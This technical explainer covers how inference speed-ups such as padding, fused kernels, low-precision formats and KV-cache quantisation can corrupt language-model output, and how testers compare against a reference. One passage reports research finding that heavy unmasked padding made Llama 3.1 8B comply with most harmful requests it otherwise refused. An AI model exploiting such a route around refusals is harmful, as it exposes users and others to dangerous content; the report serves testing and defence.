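# Checking that faster inference leaves a language model's output correct

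## How a language model is served and what the speed-ups change

A large language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues. Its maker trains it once, then runs it for every user request. Running the model this way is called inference, and the software that does it for many users at once is called an inference engine. vLLM and SGLang are two widely used open-source engines. vLLM runs hundreds of models on chips from NVIDIA, AMD, Google, Amazon and Intel, according to the project's official page, PyTorch's *vLLM*.

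Inference costs money on every request, so engineers work hard to make it faster. They pad inputs to fixed shapes, merge several operations into one program on the chip, store numbers with fewer bits, and have a small model guess tokens for the large one to check. A mistake in any of these seldom stops the program. It keeps returning fluent text, but the text may be slightly worse throughout or badly wrong on a few inputs. Testers therefore check a speed-up by comparing its output with output they trust. People disagree about which output to trust and how close the match has to be.

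### One request, from prompt to reply

When a user sends "The capital of France is", the engine first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up each token's number in a fixed vocabulary. It then turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through the model's layers in order. Wu and Xu (2026) ran the measurements in *Behavioral Consistency in Machine Learning* on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model with 28 layers and 152,064 token indices.

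Each layer does two things. Attention moves information between positions in the text. For every position the layer computes three vectors: a query, a key and a value. It multiplies the query of the current position, number by number, with the key of each position up to and including that one, and adds up the products to get a score. Softmax, a function that turns any list of scores into positive weights with a sum of one, converts the scores into proportions, and the layer adds up the value vectors in those proportions. Xiao and Zhu (2026), in *Foundations of Large Language Models*, write the whole step as

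softmax(q Kᵀ / √d) V

where q is the query, K and V hold the keys and values of all positions so far, and d is the length of a vector. After attention, a feed-forward network transforms each position on its own.

When the last layer has finished, the model multiplies the vector at the final position by one more matrix. The result is a list of logits, one raw score for each token in the vocabulary, and another softmax converts the logits z into next-token probabilities p:

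pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Logits of 20, 19 and 17 for three tokens, with all others far behind, give probabilities of 70.5, 25.9 and 3.5 per cent. Only the differences between logits matter, so 120, 119 and 117 would give the same three probabilities. The engine then picks a token at random according to these probabilities. Before converting logits to probabilities, an operator can divide them by a number called the temperature. A low temperature favours the leading tokens more strongly. At temperature zero, the engine always takes the most probable token, which is called greedy decoding.

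Say the engine picks "Paris". It appends the token to the text and runs the model again for the next one, repeating this until a special end token appears. The keys and values of the earlier tokens do not change, so the engine keeps them in memory, in what is called the KV cache, and reuses them at each step. The engine first processes the whole prompt in one parallel pass, which fills the cache (the prefill phase), and then produces one token at a time (the decode phase). Xiao and Zhu point out that the chip's computing power limits prefill, whereas decoding spends most of its time fetching data from memory.

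Most models run on GPUs, chips that do thousands of calculations in parallel. A single request leaves most of a GPU idle, so engines process many users' requests together as a batch. Under continuous batching, the scheduler revises the batch after every step, removing finished replies and adding waiting requests without holding up the others. On one GPU, Wu and Xu's copy of vLLM processed 2,988 prompt tokens per second when it took prompts singly and 26,452 in batches of 50. However, the size of the batch can slightly alter the logits of every request in it. Gordic's *Inside vLLM* lists two other features that save memory. Paged attention cuts the KV cache into small blocks that fit wherever memory is free, and prefix caching lets requests with the same opening text share one stored copy of its keys and values.

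### Rounding

Computers store most of these numbers in floating-point form, with a sign, an exponent that sets the number's size, and a fraction (or mantissa) that supplies its digits. The fraction has a fixed length, so any digits that don't fit are lost. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, an article from the AI company Thinking Machines, gives an example in ordinary decimals. With room for three digits, 1230 + 23.4 comes to 1250, because the exact sum, 1253.4, has five digits.

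The order of additions can change a computed total. On a computer, (0.1 + 1e20) − 1e20 gives 0, because the 0.1 is lost when added to such a large number, while 0.1 + (1e20 − 1e20) gives 0.1. Thinking Machines added the same eight numbers 10,000 times in shuffled orders and got 102 different totals, though the true total is zero. The same order always gives the same total. But a kernel, which is a program that performs one operation on a GPU, may add up thousands of products for each number it outputs. It divides the sum among many cores to run faster, and dividing it differently changes the order of additions.

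The size of these errors depends on the number format. *Reliable Evaluation Protocol for Low-Precision Retrieval* (2025) sets out how three common formats divide their bits. In bfloat16, the gap between neighbouring numbers that the format can represent is 2ᵉ⁻⁷ between 2ᵉ and 2ᵉ⁺¹ (Chen, Somasundaram and colleagues, *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes*, 2026). For numbers from 16 to 32, e is 4, so the gap is 2⁻³, or 0.125. The same reasoning gives the other entries here.

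| Format | Exponent bits | Fraction bits | Spacing, 1 to 2 | Spacing, 16 to 32 | Spacing, 1,024 to 2,048 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 | 8 | 23 | 0.00000012 | 0.0000019 | 0.00012 |
| FP16 | 5 | 10 | 0.00098 | 0.016 | 1 |
| bfloat16 | 8 | 7 | 0.0078 | 0.125 | 8 |

*The Path Not Taken* (2025) calculates that the gap between neighbouring bfloat16 numbers is 0.39 to 0.78 per cent of the number itself, which gives a precision of two or three significant decimal digits. Engineers accept this because bfloat16 covers the same range of sizes as FP32 in half the memory.

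Leading logits often fall between 16 and 32, where bfloat16 values are 0.125 apart, a gap wide enough to change the reply. Two tokens with exact logits of 20.06 and 20.04 both round to 20.0, so they tie, and a greedy decoder chooses between them by a fixed tie-breaking rule. If a different order of additions raises the second logit from 20.04 to 20.07, it rounds to 20.125 and becomes the larger of the two. A tie in this range can hide a preference of up to about 53 to 47, which corresponds to a logit gap of 0.125. Rounding errors can be larger for logits further from zero. Chen and colleagues start with logits of 0 and 1, which give probabilities of 27 and 73 per cent, and subtract 1,025 from both. In exact arithmetic the probabilities would not change, but in bfloat16 both logits round to −1,024 and the probabilities become 50 per cent each.

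*Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports a case in which a real model's most likely next token changed between system configurations. The model answered the same question on two configurations, both times in bfloat16 with greedy decoding. Where the answers first differed, one run gave "know" a probability of 49.75 per cent and "have" 43.91 per cent. The other gave "have" 46.65 per cent and "know" 46.64 per cent.

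Du, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, state exactly when the greedy choice changes. A rival token overtakes the leader when the error in its logit, minus the error in the leader's logit, exceeds the leader's margin. An error that raises all logits equally therefore does not change the choice. They ran TinyLlama-1.1B, a small open model, on 100 school mathematics problems, once in bfloat16 and once in FP16, and the answers differed on 59. In 30 of those, the two leading logits had tied exactly in bfloat16, whereas the median margin was about 5.9 in the cases where the answers agreed. The model predicts each token from the text so far, including the tokens it has already generated, so one changed token can alter the rest of the answer. In 24 of the 59 cases, the two answers also had different lengths.

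### What each speed-up does

Padding lets an engine fit inputs of unequal length into a single rectangular block of numbers, called a tensor. If a batch holds one prompt of three tokens and another of eight, the engine puts five filler tokens in front of the shorter one. Some compilers and AI chips work only with shapes fixed in advance, so the engine pads every input up to the next permitted length. An attention mask makes the model ignore the filler by adding a large negative number to the attention score of every filler position before the softmax, which reduces that position's weight to zero.

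A fused kernel does the work of several successive operations. Textbook attention uses separate kernels to multiply queries by keys, scale the scores, apply the softmax and multiply by the values. Each kernel rounds its result to the working format and writes it to memory, where the next kernel reads it. A fused version such as FlashAttention performs all these steps in one kernel. This avoids writing intermediate results to memory and reading them back. It also changes where rounding happens, because the intermediate numbers stay in FP32 on the chip until the end.

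Quantisation stores numbers with fewer bits. In its simplest form, the engineer picks a scale, divides each weight by it and keeps the nearest whole number. With a scale of 0.1, a weight of 0.37 becomes 3.7, the computer stores 4, and the kernel reads it back as 0.4. One byte holds whole numbers from −128 to 127, so this scale covers weights from −12.8 to 12.7, but a weight of 0.04 rounds to zero. A scale of 0.01 would keep 0.37 exactly, as 37, but could not represent anything above 1.27. Engineers reduce this problem by choosing a separate scale for each row or column of a matrix. They also quantise activations (the numbers that pass between layers) and the KV cache. Numbers stored in fewer bits take less time to fetch, which helps most in the decode phase.

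In speculative decoding, a small draft model proposes the next few tokens, and the full model checks them all in one pass, keeping or rejecting each by a fixed acceptance rule. According to the vLLM developers (2026), the extra work uses mostly spare computing power on the GPU at batch size 1, but at batch size 256 every rejected token takes the place of useful work.

### Three kinds of speed-up

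*When LLMs Get Significantly Worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) classifies speed-ups by how they affect the function the model computes. Many only reorder the arithmetic, including fused kernels, the KV cache, batching, and padding with a correct mask. With infinitely precise numbers, these would return the same logits as the plain implementation.

Speculative decoding performs computations that plain decoding does not, and a particular run may produce a different text. But it keeps the same output distribution, so over many runs each text should turn up as often as before. Engineers call a speed-up lossless if, in exact arithmetic, it leaves the output distribution unchanged. vLLM's *Speculative Decoding* documentation claims this property only "up to the precision limits of hardware numerics".

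Quantisation, by contrast, changes the function the model computes. A model that stores a weight of 0.37 as 0.4 is slightly different from the original, even if all its arithmetic is exact. Sparsity, which sets some weights to zero, also changes the function.

Kübler and colleagues argue that 16-bit arithmetic blurs the distinction between lossless and lossy speed-ups, which is sharp in theory. Wu and Xu gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct 500 questions and recorded the logits for the first token of each reply. They compared fused and unfused attention, which compute the same function. In FP32, the largest logit difference on a typical prompt was less than 0.0001, and the most probable token never changed. In bfloat16, the largest difference averaged 2.08, and the most probable token changed on 8.0 per cent of prompts. Rounding all the weights in the model's linear layers to an 8-bit format, which is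 a lossy step, changed it on only 3.6 per cent. The experiment covers one model, short prompts and a single token per reply, so the percentages may not carry over to other settings. It does show that a lossless speed-up can disturb the output more than a lossy one.

### The reference and the meaning of "correct"

To find out whether a speed-up has damaged a model's output, a tester compares the optimised version with a reference. The reference is the implementation whose output the tester takes as correct, and the optimised version is the same model with one or more speed-ups. The tester has to specify the reference's software as well as its model, because the same weights give different logits in different programs. Kübler and colleagues therefore test against a baseline "model (and inference stack)". Wu and Xu specify the Hugging Face Transformers library, FP32 numbers and PyTorch's fused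 attention.

The choice of reference can change which kernel looks faulty. If the reference is textbook attention in bfloat16, the fused kernel changes 8.0 per cent of first tokens and looks faulty. Measured against FP32, however, the fused bfloat16 kernel changes 1.8 per cent and the textbook one 7.4 per cent, so the fused kernel is the more accurate of the two. FP32 is not always the natural reference either. OpenAI's gpt-oss, as Kübler and colleagues note, comes natively in a mixed 4-bit format, so its quantised weights are the original.

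Once the reference is chosen, there are still six standards for judging whether a kernel's output is correct. The strictest requires output identical to the reference's in every bit. Some researchers want a proof that the optimised kernel computes the same function as the reference, often using exact numbers, which leaves out rounding. Testers who accept rounding can pass a kernel if its output numbers stay within a fixed distance of the reference's. Wu and Xu limit how far next-token probabilities may move. Kübler and colleagues compare how many benchmark questions each version answers correctly. An operator may also consider a speed-up sound as long as monitoring and user complaints reveal no fault. The same kernel can pass by one standard and fail by another. Fused attention in bfloat16 would pass a proof over exact numbers because it computes the textbook formula, but its bits differ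 from those of the unfused version, and switching to it moves the next-token probabilities about twice as far as 8-bit weights do. That comparison used the first token of 500 replies, which can't show whether a user would notice the change.

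## How padding, custom kernels and low precision corrupt output

The differences Wu and Xu measured came from rounding alone, since every kernel they compared worked as intended. Production software also contains mistakes, such as a mask that fails to hide padding, a kernel that skips the end of a row, or a number too large for its format. These mistakes can change the output much more than rounding does, and the program will still return text.

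### Padding and the attention mask

A padded batch is a rectangular array of tokens with one prompt per row. The engine pads shorter prompts to the full row length with a pad token, a vocabulary entry with no meaning, placed either before the prompt (left padding) or after it (right padding).

The padding side matters because the engine reads the next-token logits from the last column of the padded batch. With left padding, that column holds the last real token of every prompt. With right padding, the shorter prompts end in pad tokens, and the model has to continue from those. The mask doesn't prevent this, which confused a user in the forum thread *The effect of padding_side*. It stops other positions from attending to pads but doesn't change which column the engine reads. Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation* advises padding on the left, because these models weren't trained to continue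 from pad tokens, and also passing the mask. The library's tokenizers still pad on the right by default, but a 2026 change, Transformers' *Fix false positive right-padding warning for decoder-only models in pipeline*, made the text-generation pipeline switch to left padding automatically.

Without a mask, padding takes attention weight away from real tokens. Suppose two real tokens have attention scores of 2 and 1, which the softmax turns into weights of 0.73 and 0.27. Adding one unmasked pad token with a score of 1 changes the weights to 0.58, 0.21 and 0.21. If the first token's value is 10 and the other values are zero, the layer outputs 5.8 instead of 7.3.

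A mask prevents pads from taking attention only if the negative number it adds to their scores is large enough in magnitude. If that number is −10, a single pad keeps a weight of about 0.00001, which is harmless, but a thousand pads in the same row together take 1.2 per cent of the attention.

Tokens also need position numbers, because attention alone doesn't account for word order. A three-token prompt padded on the left to eight tokens sits in columns 5, 6 and 7, counting from 0, but its tokens should still be numbered 0, 1 and 2. Engines get these numbers by counting only the tokens that the mask marks as real. The Transformers library's text generation function has done this automatically, but a program that called a Llama model directly got column numbers unless it supplied its own position numbers.

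The effect of a wrong position number depends on the model. Llama and Qwen use rotary positions, which make attention scores depend on the distance between tokens rather than their absolute positions, so adding 5 to every position number changes nothing except the rounding. Some older models learned a separate vector for each position, so the same shift changes their input. Any model's output suffers if prefill and decode number positions differently. For example, if prefill numbers the prompt 0, 1 and 2, and decode numbers the first new token 8 instead of 3, decode has skipped five positions.

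Some padding faults affect far fewer inputs than a missing mask does. In *Bug Report*, Hugging Face user atbolsh describes one in Gemma 4, a Google model that accepts images and audio as well as text. On one mixed-input prompt, exactly seven left pads corrupted the prefill logits so badly that the most probable next token became an audio marker. Neighbouring pad lengths gave normal results, and two versions of the Transformers library reproduced the corruption bit for bit. A missing mask would do some damage at every length, so a single bad length points to an error in how the software handles particular tensor shapes.

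### Padding outside attention

A mask works because attention reads a stored list of tokens and can skip some of them. State-space models such as Mamba instead keep a fixed-size state and update it with each token, so a pad's effect on the state carries over to later tokens. Take a toy model that halves its state at every step and adds the new input. Starting from zero, inputs of 1 and then 2 leave a state of 2.5. If a pad with an input of 3 comes first, the same two tokens leave a state of 3.25.

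*Falcon Mamba* (Zuo, Velikanov and colleagues, 2024) describes how the team dealt with this in a model with 7.27 billion parameters and no attention. Right padding did no harm in training, where the loss calculation ignored the pads, but in use it would put the pads into the state just before the model predicts the next token. The team therefore pads on the left. Left padding alone would still leave the pads in the state, and they would also leak into the first real tokens, because each layer contains a convolution that blends every position with the three before it. The code sets the hidden values at pad positions to zero before the convolution to protect those tokens, and again afterwards to remove anything the convolution has put there. In the toy model, zeroing the pad's input leaves the state at 0 until the first real token arrives, and the result is 2.5 again.

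Engineers also pad the vocabulary, because GPUs multiply matrices faster when the sizes are round numbers. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct computes 152,064 logits, which is 594 times 256, but its tokenizer defines about 400 fewer tokens. Training pushes the spare logits down, because their entries never occur in the text, but not to minus infinity. If 400 spare logits were each 15 below the highest logit, together they would take about 0.012 per cent of the probability, and the engine would pick an index that maps to no text about once in 8,000 tokens. The engine should set the spare logits to minus infinity before the softmax. A tester who compares full lists of logits should leave out the spare entries, since two correct engines may fill them differently, and check separately that no reply contains a spare index.

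### How much damage visible padding does

In *Silent Tokens, Loud Effects*, Himelstein, LeVi and colleagues (2025) measured the effects of unmasked padding. They put up to 128 pad tokens in front of each prompt to ten chat models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, and supplied a mask that marked the pads as real input. The results are therefore no evidence against correct padding, which gives pads no weight. The number of pads is realistic, since a 20-token question batched with a 2,000-token document gets 1,980.

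Padding degraded the output of older and smaller models most. The researchers had each model answer 128 questions and scored the answers against reference answers, by shared words and by similarity of meaning. Both scores fell sharply with four or more padding tokens for the 7B and 13B versions of Llama 2 and for Qwen-1.8B. Llama-2-7B answered "Are you a human?" sensibly with four padding tokens, returned nothing with eight, and produced fragments of German and strings of zeros with sixteen. The two Gemma models kept their scores at every padding length and sometimes improved, which suggests that the scores are somewhat noisy.

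They then tested Llama 3.1 8B on 200 harmful requests and had another model, Llama Guard 3, judge the replies. With fewer than 32 pads, the model mostly refused. With 128 pads, it complied with 155 requests (77.5 per cent). Llama 3.1 8B was not among the five models whose answers deteriorated badly, so an operator who checked only the quality of ordinary answers could have missed the drop in refusals.

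Padding changed the model's social bias in no consistent or predictable direction. The researchers used a benchmark in which the right answer to ambiguous questions is "can't be determined". As they added pads, Llama 3.1 8B's bias about age tended to fall, while its bias about physical appearance on ambiguous questions rose until there were 16 pads and then declined. One question asked whether a grandfather or his grandson was uncomfortable with a phone, and gave no clue. The model chose the grandfather with no pads, declined to choose with one or two, and chose the grandson with sixteen.

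### The padding test

A tester can catch most of these faults by running a prompt alone and unpadded, then comparing its logits with those from other runs of the same prompt. The other runs use every number of pads from 1 to about 64, and batches with short, long and identical prompts. Testing every length matters because a test at only 8, 16 and 32 pads would have missed the Gemma 4 fault at seven pads.

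The logits will seldom match exactly, because a wider row changes how a kernel divides up its sums. Repeating the test in FP32 can distinguish rounding from a real fault. Rounding differences shrink to almost nothing, as they did in Wu and Xu's comparison of attention kernels, but an unmasked pad token with an attention weight of 0.21 distorts the output just as much in any format.

A sharper check keeps the shape fixed and changes only what the mask should hide. The tester replaces the pad token with another word, or the neighbour's text with different text of the same length. If the mask works, the hidden tokens have a weight of exactly zero and the additions happen in the same order, so the logits of the tested prompt should not change by a single bit. In mixture-of-experts models, which send each token to a few of many sub-networks, the neighbour test can fail even when the mask works,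 because the neighbour's text can change how many tokens each sub-network handles at once, which can change the rounding.

*Generate*, a set of tests in the Transformers library, contains a simple version of the procedure. It has a model continue two prompts greedily for ten tokens and compares the text with a stored answer. Then it adds extra left padding, confirms that the input is longer, and requires the same text. The test takes little enough compute to run on every code change. But it tries only one amount of extra padding, and a fault can shift the logits substantially without changing any of the ten greedy choices.

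*Serving Masked Diffusion LLMs* (Amin, Afroz and colleagues, 2026) gives three conditions under which batching cannot harm quality. Padding must not change a request's attention mask or position numbers, whatever the batch size. Each request must draw its random choices from its own stream of random numbers. The kernels that process a batch must produce exactly the same numbers as the kernels that process a single request. The paper gives these conditions for masked diffusion models, which fill in a block of blank tokens over several passes, but none of the conditions is specific to that design.

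These conditions come from reasoning, and Amin and colleagues did not test them. They measured 74 and 76 per cent accuracy on school mathematics with one request at a time, and left the check at batch sizes 8 and 16 for later work. In 16-bit arithmetic the requirement on kernels usually fails, because the rounding changes with the batch. Batching is then harmless only to the extent that these rounding differences are harmless. The padding test covers masks, positions and kernels. To check the random streams, a tester can fix the seed of one request, change the other requests in its batch, and see whether its sampled text stays the same.

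A fault that appears only when several users send requests at once is easy to mistake for a batching fault. In the forum thread *Never ending inference until it reaches max context length*, an operator running OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b on vLLM got good output with one user, but when two users each sent about 50,000 tokens at once, the model repeated words until it hit the length limit. The operator's command allowed the engine to process only one sequence at a time, so the two prompts should never have shared a batch. The cause may lie in the cache or the scheduler.

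### Faults inside a kernel

A GPU kernel runs as thousands of small threads, and a programmer who merges several operations into one kernel takes over details that a standard library would otherwise handle, such as keeping threads from interfering with each other. Suppose a running total is 10, and two threads are to add 3 and 4. If both read the 10 before either writes, the first writes 13, the second overwrites it with 14, and the correct total of 17 never appears. This is a data race. The result depends on timing, so the kernel may be right a thousand times and wrong under heavy load. Unless a kernel deliberately leaves the order of additions open, its rounding should repeat exactly, so running the same input in the same shape many times can expose a race. Repeated runs can't show that a kernel has no races, but some kernels can be proven free of them.

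Kernels can also introduce faults at the edges of large matrices, which they process in tiles. A row of 100 tokens in tiles of 32 makes three full tiles with 4 tokens left over. A kernel that rounds the number of tiles down stops after 96 tokens and ignores the last four, which in a chat prompt may well hold the question. A kernel that rounds up and loads a full fourth tile also reads whatever 28 numbers lie in memory past the end of the row. Both kernels handle prompts of 96 or 128 tokens correctly, so a tester should try lengths just below, at and just above every multiple of the tile size.

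A kernel can check every load against the matrix's edge, which takes time, or the engine can pad the matrix so that every tile is full. Some kernels in llama.cpp, an open-source engine for running models on ordinary computers, depend on such padding. A change to llama.cpp's Vulkan backend removed the edge checks when one fused attention kernel loads its mask. The change relies on the mask's height always being a multiple of a padding constant, and on that constant being a multiple of the tile's height. This is sound as long as both facts hold, but someone who later changed the constant could break the kernel without editing it.

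Kernels for quantised numbers must clip values that are too large or too small to store, and this step is easy to omit. At a scale of 0.1, the number 13.0 becomes 130, but a signed byte can hold at most 127. A correct kernel clips 130 to 127, which reads back as 12.7, a small error. Without clipping, the stored byte wraps round to −126 and reads back as −12.6. Only values outside the range are affected, and these are rare, so the model may behave normally on most prompts.

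A kernel can also fail because the chip does not work as documented. Kübler, Kurtić and colleagues, in *The State of FP8 KV-Cache and Attention Quantization in vLLM*, tested a version of FlashAttention that stores keys and values in eight bits. They hid a fact in a text of 128,000 tokens and asked the model to find it. The model found it 91 per cent of the time with bfloat16 attention and 13 per cent of the time with the 8-bit kernel. According to NVIDIA's documentation, Hopper chips add up 8-bit products in FP32, but in practice the intermediate totals lose precision when the sum is long.

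Attention sums over every token in the context, so with 100,000 tokens the average weight is 0.00001. If the running total is 1 and the register can only move in steps of, say, 0.0001, adding 0.00001 leaves the total unchanged. Short prompts don't come near this point, so the kernel would have passed tests that used only short prompts.

Moving the partial totals into a true FP32 register at intervals brought the score back to 89 per cent. This repair slows prefill on some models, and users can switch it off, but Kübler, Kurtić and colleagues recommend extensive accuracy testing for anyone who does. NVIDIA's newer Blackwell chips do not need the repair, so the same kernel source can be correct on one generation of hardware and badly wrong on another.

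### From overflow to a row of exclamation marks

The largest number that FP16 can hold is 65,504, so a product such as 300 × 300 = 90,000 does not fit, and the chip stores infinity. Some arithmetic with infinity is defined, but infinity minus infinity, infinity divided by infinity, and zero times infinity are not, so the chip returns NaN ("not a number") for them.

Softmax can overflow in FP16 even when the scores are modest. It takes the exponential of each score, and the exponential of 12 is 162,755, which is too large for FP16. The numerator and denominator both become infinite, and the weight becomes NaN. Well-written kernels avoid this by first subtracting the largest score from all the scores, so that no exponential exceeds 1. A programmer trying to speed up the kernel might drop this step because it doesn't change the result in exact arithmetic.

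Left padding can produce a NaN without any overflow. A pad at the start of a row has only itself and other pads to attend to. If the mask gives all of them a score of minus infinity, every exponential is zero, and the softmax divides zero by zero.

A NaN spreads because any sum or product that includes it is also NaN. If one token's key contains a NaN, its attention score is NaN. The softmax divides by a total that includes this score, so every weight for that query becomes NaN. The last position in a prompt attends to all the others, so one bad token anywhere can ruin the logits. An additive mask doesn't prevent this, because adding a large negative number to NaN still gives NaN. A NaN on a padding token therefore reaches the real tokens even when the mask is correct.

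All 152,064 logits are now NaN, and greedy decoding has to choose the largest. *FP8, KV Cache Quantization, and the "!!!!" Bug* (2026), a blog post on one such failure, explains what happens. A search for the largest number starts with entry 0 and replaces it whenever a later entry is greater. Every comparison with NaN is false, so entry 0 is never replaced. (Some libraries rank NaN above all numbers and return the first one they find, which here is also entry 0.) In many vocabularies, including Qwen's, entry 0 is the exclamation mark, because they start with a list of single characters that OpenAI designed for GPT-2. The model therefore outputs "!". That "!" is added to the damaged prompt, the next logits are also NaN, and the model outputs another "!" until it reaches the length limit.

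Users have seen this symptom in several engines. manitadayon reported it to vLLM's developers in *VLLM for Qwen 2.5 72B produces all !!!!!!!!!!!!!!!!!!!!!!!!!!!!!!!!!!!!!!! outputs*, after quantising that model to 4 bits. Every prompt produced the same output, but the same code worked for two Llama models of similar size. The report went stale without a fix. The output is consistent with NaN logits but doesn't prove them, and the fault could as easily be in the quantised weights as in the engine.

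In llama.cpp, GLM4 printed "GGG" until piDack (2024), in *llama:use F32 precision in GLM4 attention and no FA*, ran its attention in FP32 and turned off the fused attention kernel. 0cc4m (2025), in *Vulkan*, fixed incoherent output from a larger model of the same family by summing quantised products in FP32. In December 2025, JohannesGaessler fixed two overflows in the fused kernels for NVIDIA chips. *CUDA: fix FA VKQ accumulator overflow* (2025) corrected the running total of weighted values, and *CUDA: fix FP16 overflow in tile FA kernel* (2025) corrected the version of the kernel that works in tiles.

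The usual remedy for overflow is to store numbers in 16 bits and calculate in 32. A 2026 llama.cpp change, *metal*, does this for a group of feed-forward kernels, with the stated aim of avoiding "exploding math". Models that behave well in bfloat16 are particularly likely to overflow when an engine moves them to FP16, because bfloat16 covers the range of FP32 and nothing in training kept their internal values below 65,504, the FP16 maximum.

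Eight-bit formats fail differently. E4M3, the one that vLLM uses for cached keys and values, has four exponent bits, three fraction bits and no infinity.

| Format | Largest value | What a larger number becomes |
|---|---|---|
| bfloat16 | about 3.4 × 10³⁸ | infinity |
| FP16 | 65,504 | infinity |
| FP8 (E4M3) | 448 | 448, on NVIDIA chips with the saturating conversion |
| 8-bit whole number, scale 0.1 | 12.7 | 12.7 if the kernel clips, a wrong negative value if it does not |

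The blog post traces a failure of Qwen3-VL, a model for text and images, when vLLM stored its KV cache in E4M3 and computed the scales itself. The code it quotes sets the scale once, by dividing the largest key in the first request by 200. If the first request's keys reach 5, the scale is 0.025, and the cache can hold values up to 448 × 0.025, or 11.2. If the next request contains an image whose keys reach 20, every key above 11.2 comes back as exactly 11.2. Keys of 12.1, 15.3 and 19.5 become the same number, so the model can no longer use them to distinguish three parts of the image.

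The quoted code establishes this much, but the rest of the post's explanation is less certain. According to the post, identical values give a variance of zero, rounding makes that zero slightly negative, and the square root in a normalisation step then returns NaN. The post's numbers are illustrations, not measurements from a running model, and the text layers of Qwen models use normalisation that does not subtract a mean, so the NaN may well have come from somewhere else.

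A request attends only to the cached keys of its own text, so a stored NaN can affect another user's request through a shared prefix but not in general. The post instead claims that new queries attend to every cached key, so one stored NaN ruins all later requests. A scale that stays wrong until the operator restarts the server would explain repeated failures better. Storing the cache in the model's original 16-bit format, as the post recommends, avoids all of these problems but takes about twice the memory.

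An 8-bit cache doesn't always corrupt output. Kübler, Kurtić and colleagues used a fixed scale of 1.0 for every request, which covers values up to 448, and their 8-bit cache and attention lowered reasoning benchmark scores by at most one or two points. Users still report trouble with particular models. One post in the Hugging Face discussion *Endless Repetition?*, started by evilperson068, describes GLM-4.7-Flash on vLLM with an 8-bit cache printing exclamation marks or the same word without end. The opening post also complains of endless repetition in bfloat16, on a different engine, so the cache may not be the whole cause.

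### Telling a fault from an ordinary loop

NaN logits normally give token 0 every time, which can appear as an easily recognised row of exclamation marks. A repeated word or paragraph is harder to judge, because it usually means that the logits are finite, and finite logits may be wrong or correct. Healthy models also fall into loops, since each repetition makes the next more probable. *DISABLE REPEAT PENALTY or set = 1.0*, a notice about GLM-4.7-Flash from the model-packaging company Unsloth, describes occasional looping as normal in any model and frequent looping as abnormal. A detector that flags every loop would therefore flag every engine, so the useful measurement is how often the optimised version loops compared with the reference.

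A simple detector of this kind tries every period from 1 token to about 50. For each period, it counts back from the end of the reply for as long as each token equals the one that many places earlier. A row of "!" matches at period 1, and a repeated 20-token sentence matches at period 20. The detector flags the reply if the match covers, say, at least four full periods and 100 tokens. This misses loops in which a counter changes each time ("Step 41", "Step 42"), so it helps to count distinct four-token sequences as well. Most four-token sequences in ordinary prose are distinct, but a 1,000-token reply that repeats one 20-token sentence contains only about 20 distinct sequences out of 997. Reaching the length limit without producing an end token is further evidence of a loop.

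The tester then gives both versions the same prompts and counts the flags. Suppose the reference loops in 30 of 10,000 replies. If the optimised version loops in 33, the difference is well within chance, which typically produces a gap of about eight. If it loops in 60, something is wrong. A prompt that asks for the word "ha" a hundred times will trigger the detector on both versions, so it won't add to the difference. If the reference never produces non-finite logits, a single one in the optimised version is a fault, and the engine can check for them at every step.

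Both versions must use the same sampling settings, preferably with no penalty on repetition. Unsloth's notice reports that many users got poor output from GLM-4.7-Flash until they switched off the repeat penalty, which lowers the logits of tokens already in the text. A penalty can also hide a fault. In the discussion *paddleOCR-VL repeat tokens forever*, users of a text-recognition model on vLLM 0.11.1 and 0.11.2 stopped endless loops in the output with a small penalty, but one of them found the results worse. For that user, updating to version 0.12.0 ended the loops without a penalty, though the output was still strange.

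In *Increasing artefact rate on growing context on DGX Spark (glm 4.7 flash)*, an operator reports that GLM-4.7-Flash on NVIDIA's small DGX Spark computer produced more and more stray tokens and broken tool calls once the context passed about 17,000 tokens. Other users blamed the model, the sampling settings or long contexts in general. The operator answered that the same model, engine and configuration worked on another machine with an RTX PRO 6000 card, and that a driver update on the Spark had reduced the errors. Having the second machine as a reference makes a general weakness of the model unlikely, but it doesn't isolate the driver as the cause, because the two machines also differed in processor and memory.

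The complaint is also a reason to count loops separately for short, medium and long contexts. Most test prompts are short, and if one in fifty exceeds 17,000 tokens, a version that loops on all of those would raise the overall loop rate by only two percentage points. Anthropic and the operators of GLM-5 have had serving faults that their tests missed.

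## Requiring identical output, bit for bit

The strictest standard requires the same model to give the same bits for the same prompt, whatever else the server is doing. Nobody has to decide how much difference is acceptable, and a single mismatch between two runs that should match shows that something is wrong. A tester who tolerates small differences can't be as sure, because a tolerance wide enough to accept the gap between Wu and Xu's two attention kernels would also accept any fault that causes a smaller difference. Thinking Machines calls it "defeatism" to loosen the tolerance on a failing test and blame rounding.

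Repeatable output also helps developers isolate bugs that appear only when certain requests share a batch, as Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) point out in *LLM-42*. It lets an outsider check a company's reply by running the request again.

### Where the differences come from

The GPU kernels that generate text don't add numbers in the order their threads finish. Adding in that order would change the rounding from run to run, which is a common explanation for why output varies. Thinking Machines showed in September 2025 that this explanation is mostly wrong. Its researchers multiplied the same two bfloat16 matrices 1,000 times on a GPU and got identical bits every time.

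The batch size does change the result. When they multiplied a single row by a matrix, and then the same row as the first of 2,048, the two answers differed by as much as 1,669. (The matrices held numbers from −1,000 to 1,000, so products of up to a million largely cancelled, which makes the rounding look far worse than it would in a model.)

Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CoRun*, explain the cause with the example of a kernel that adds up rows of four numbers on a chip with two cores. If the batch holds one row, the kernel splits it between the cores to keep both busy, and the total is (a + b) + (c + d). If the batch holds four rows, whole rows are enough to keep both cores busy, so each core adds its rows from left to right, which gives ((a + b) + c) + d.

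Suppose the row is 1000, 4, 4, 4 and the computer keeps three significant digits. Adding from left to right gives 1000, because each 4 is lost to rounding. If two cores each add half the row, the first gets 1000 and the second gets 8, and 1000 + 8 rounds to 1010. The exact sum is 1012. Both kernels are working as designed, but which answer the user gets depends on how many other people are using the server at that moment.

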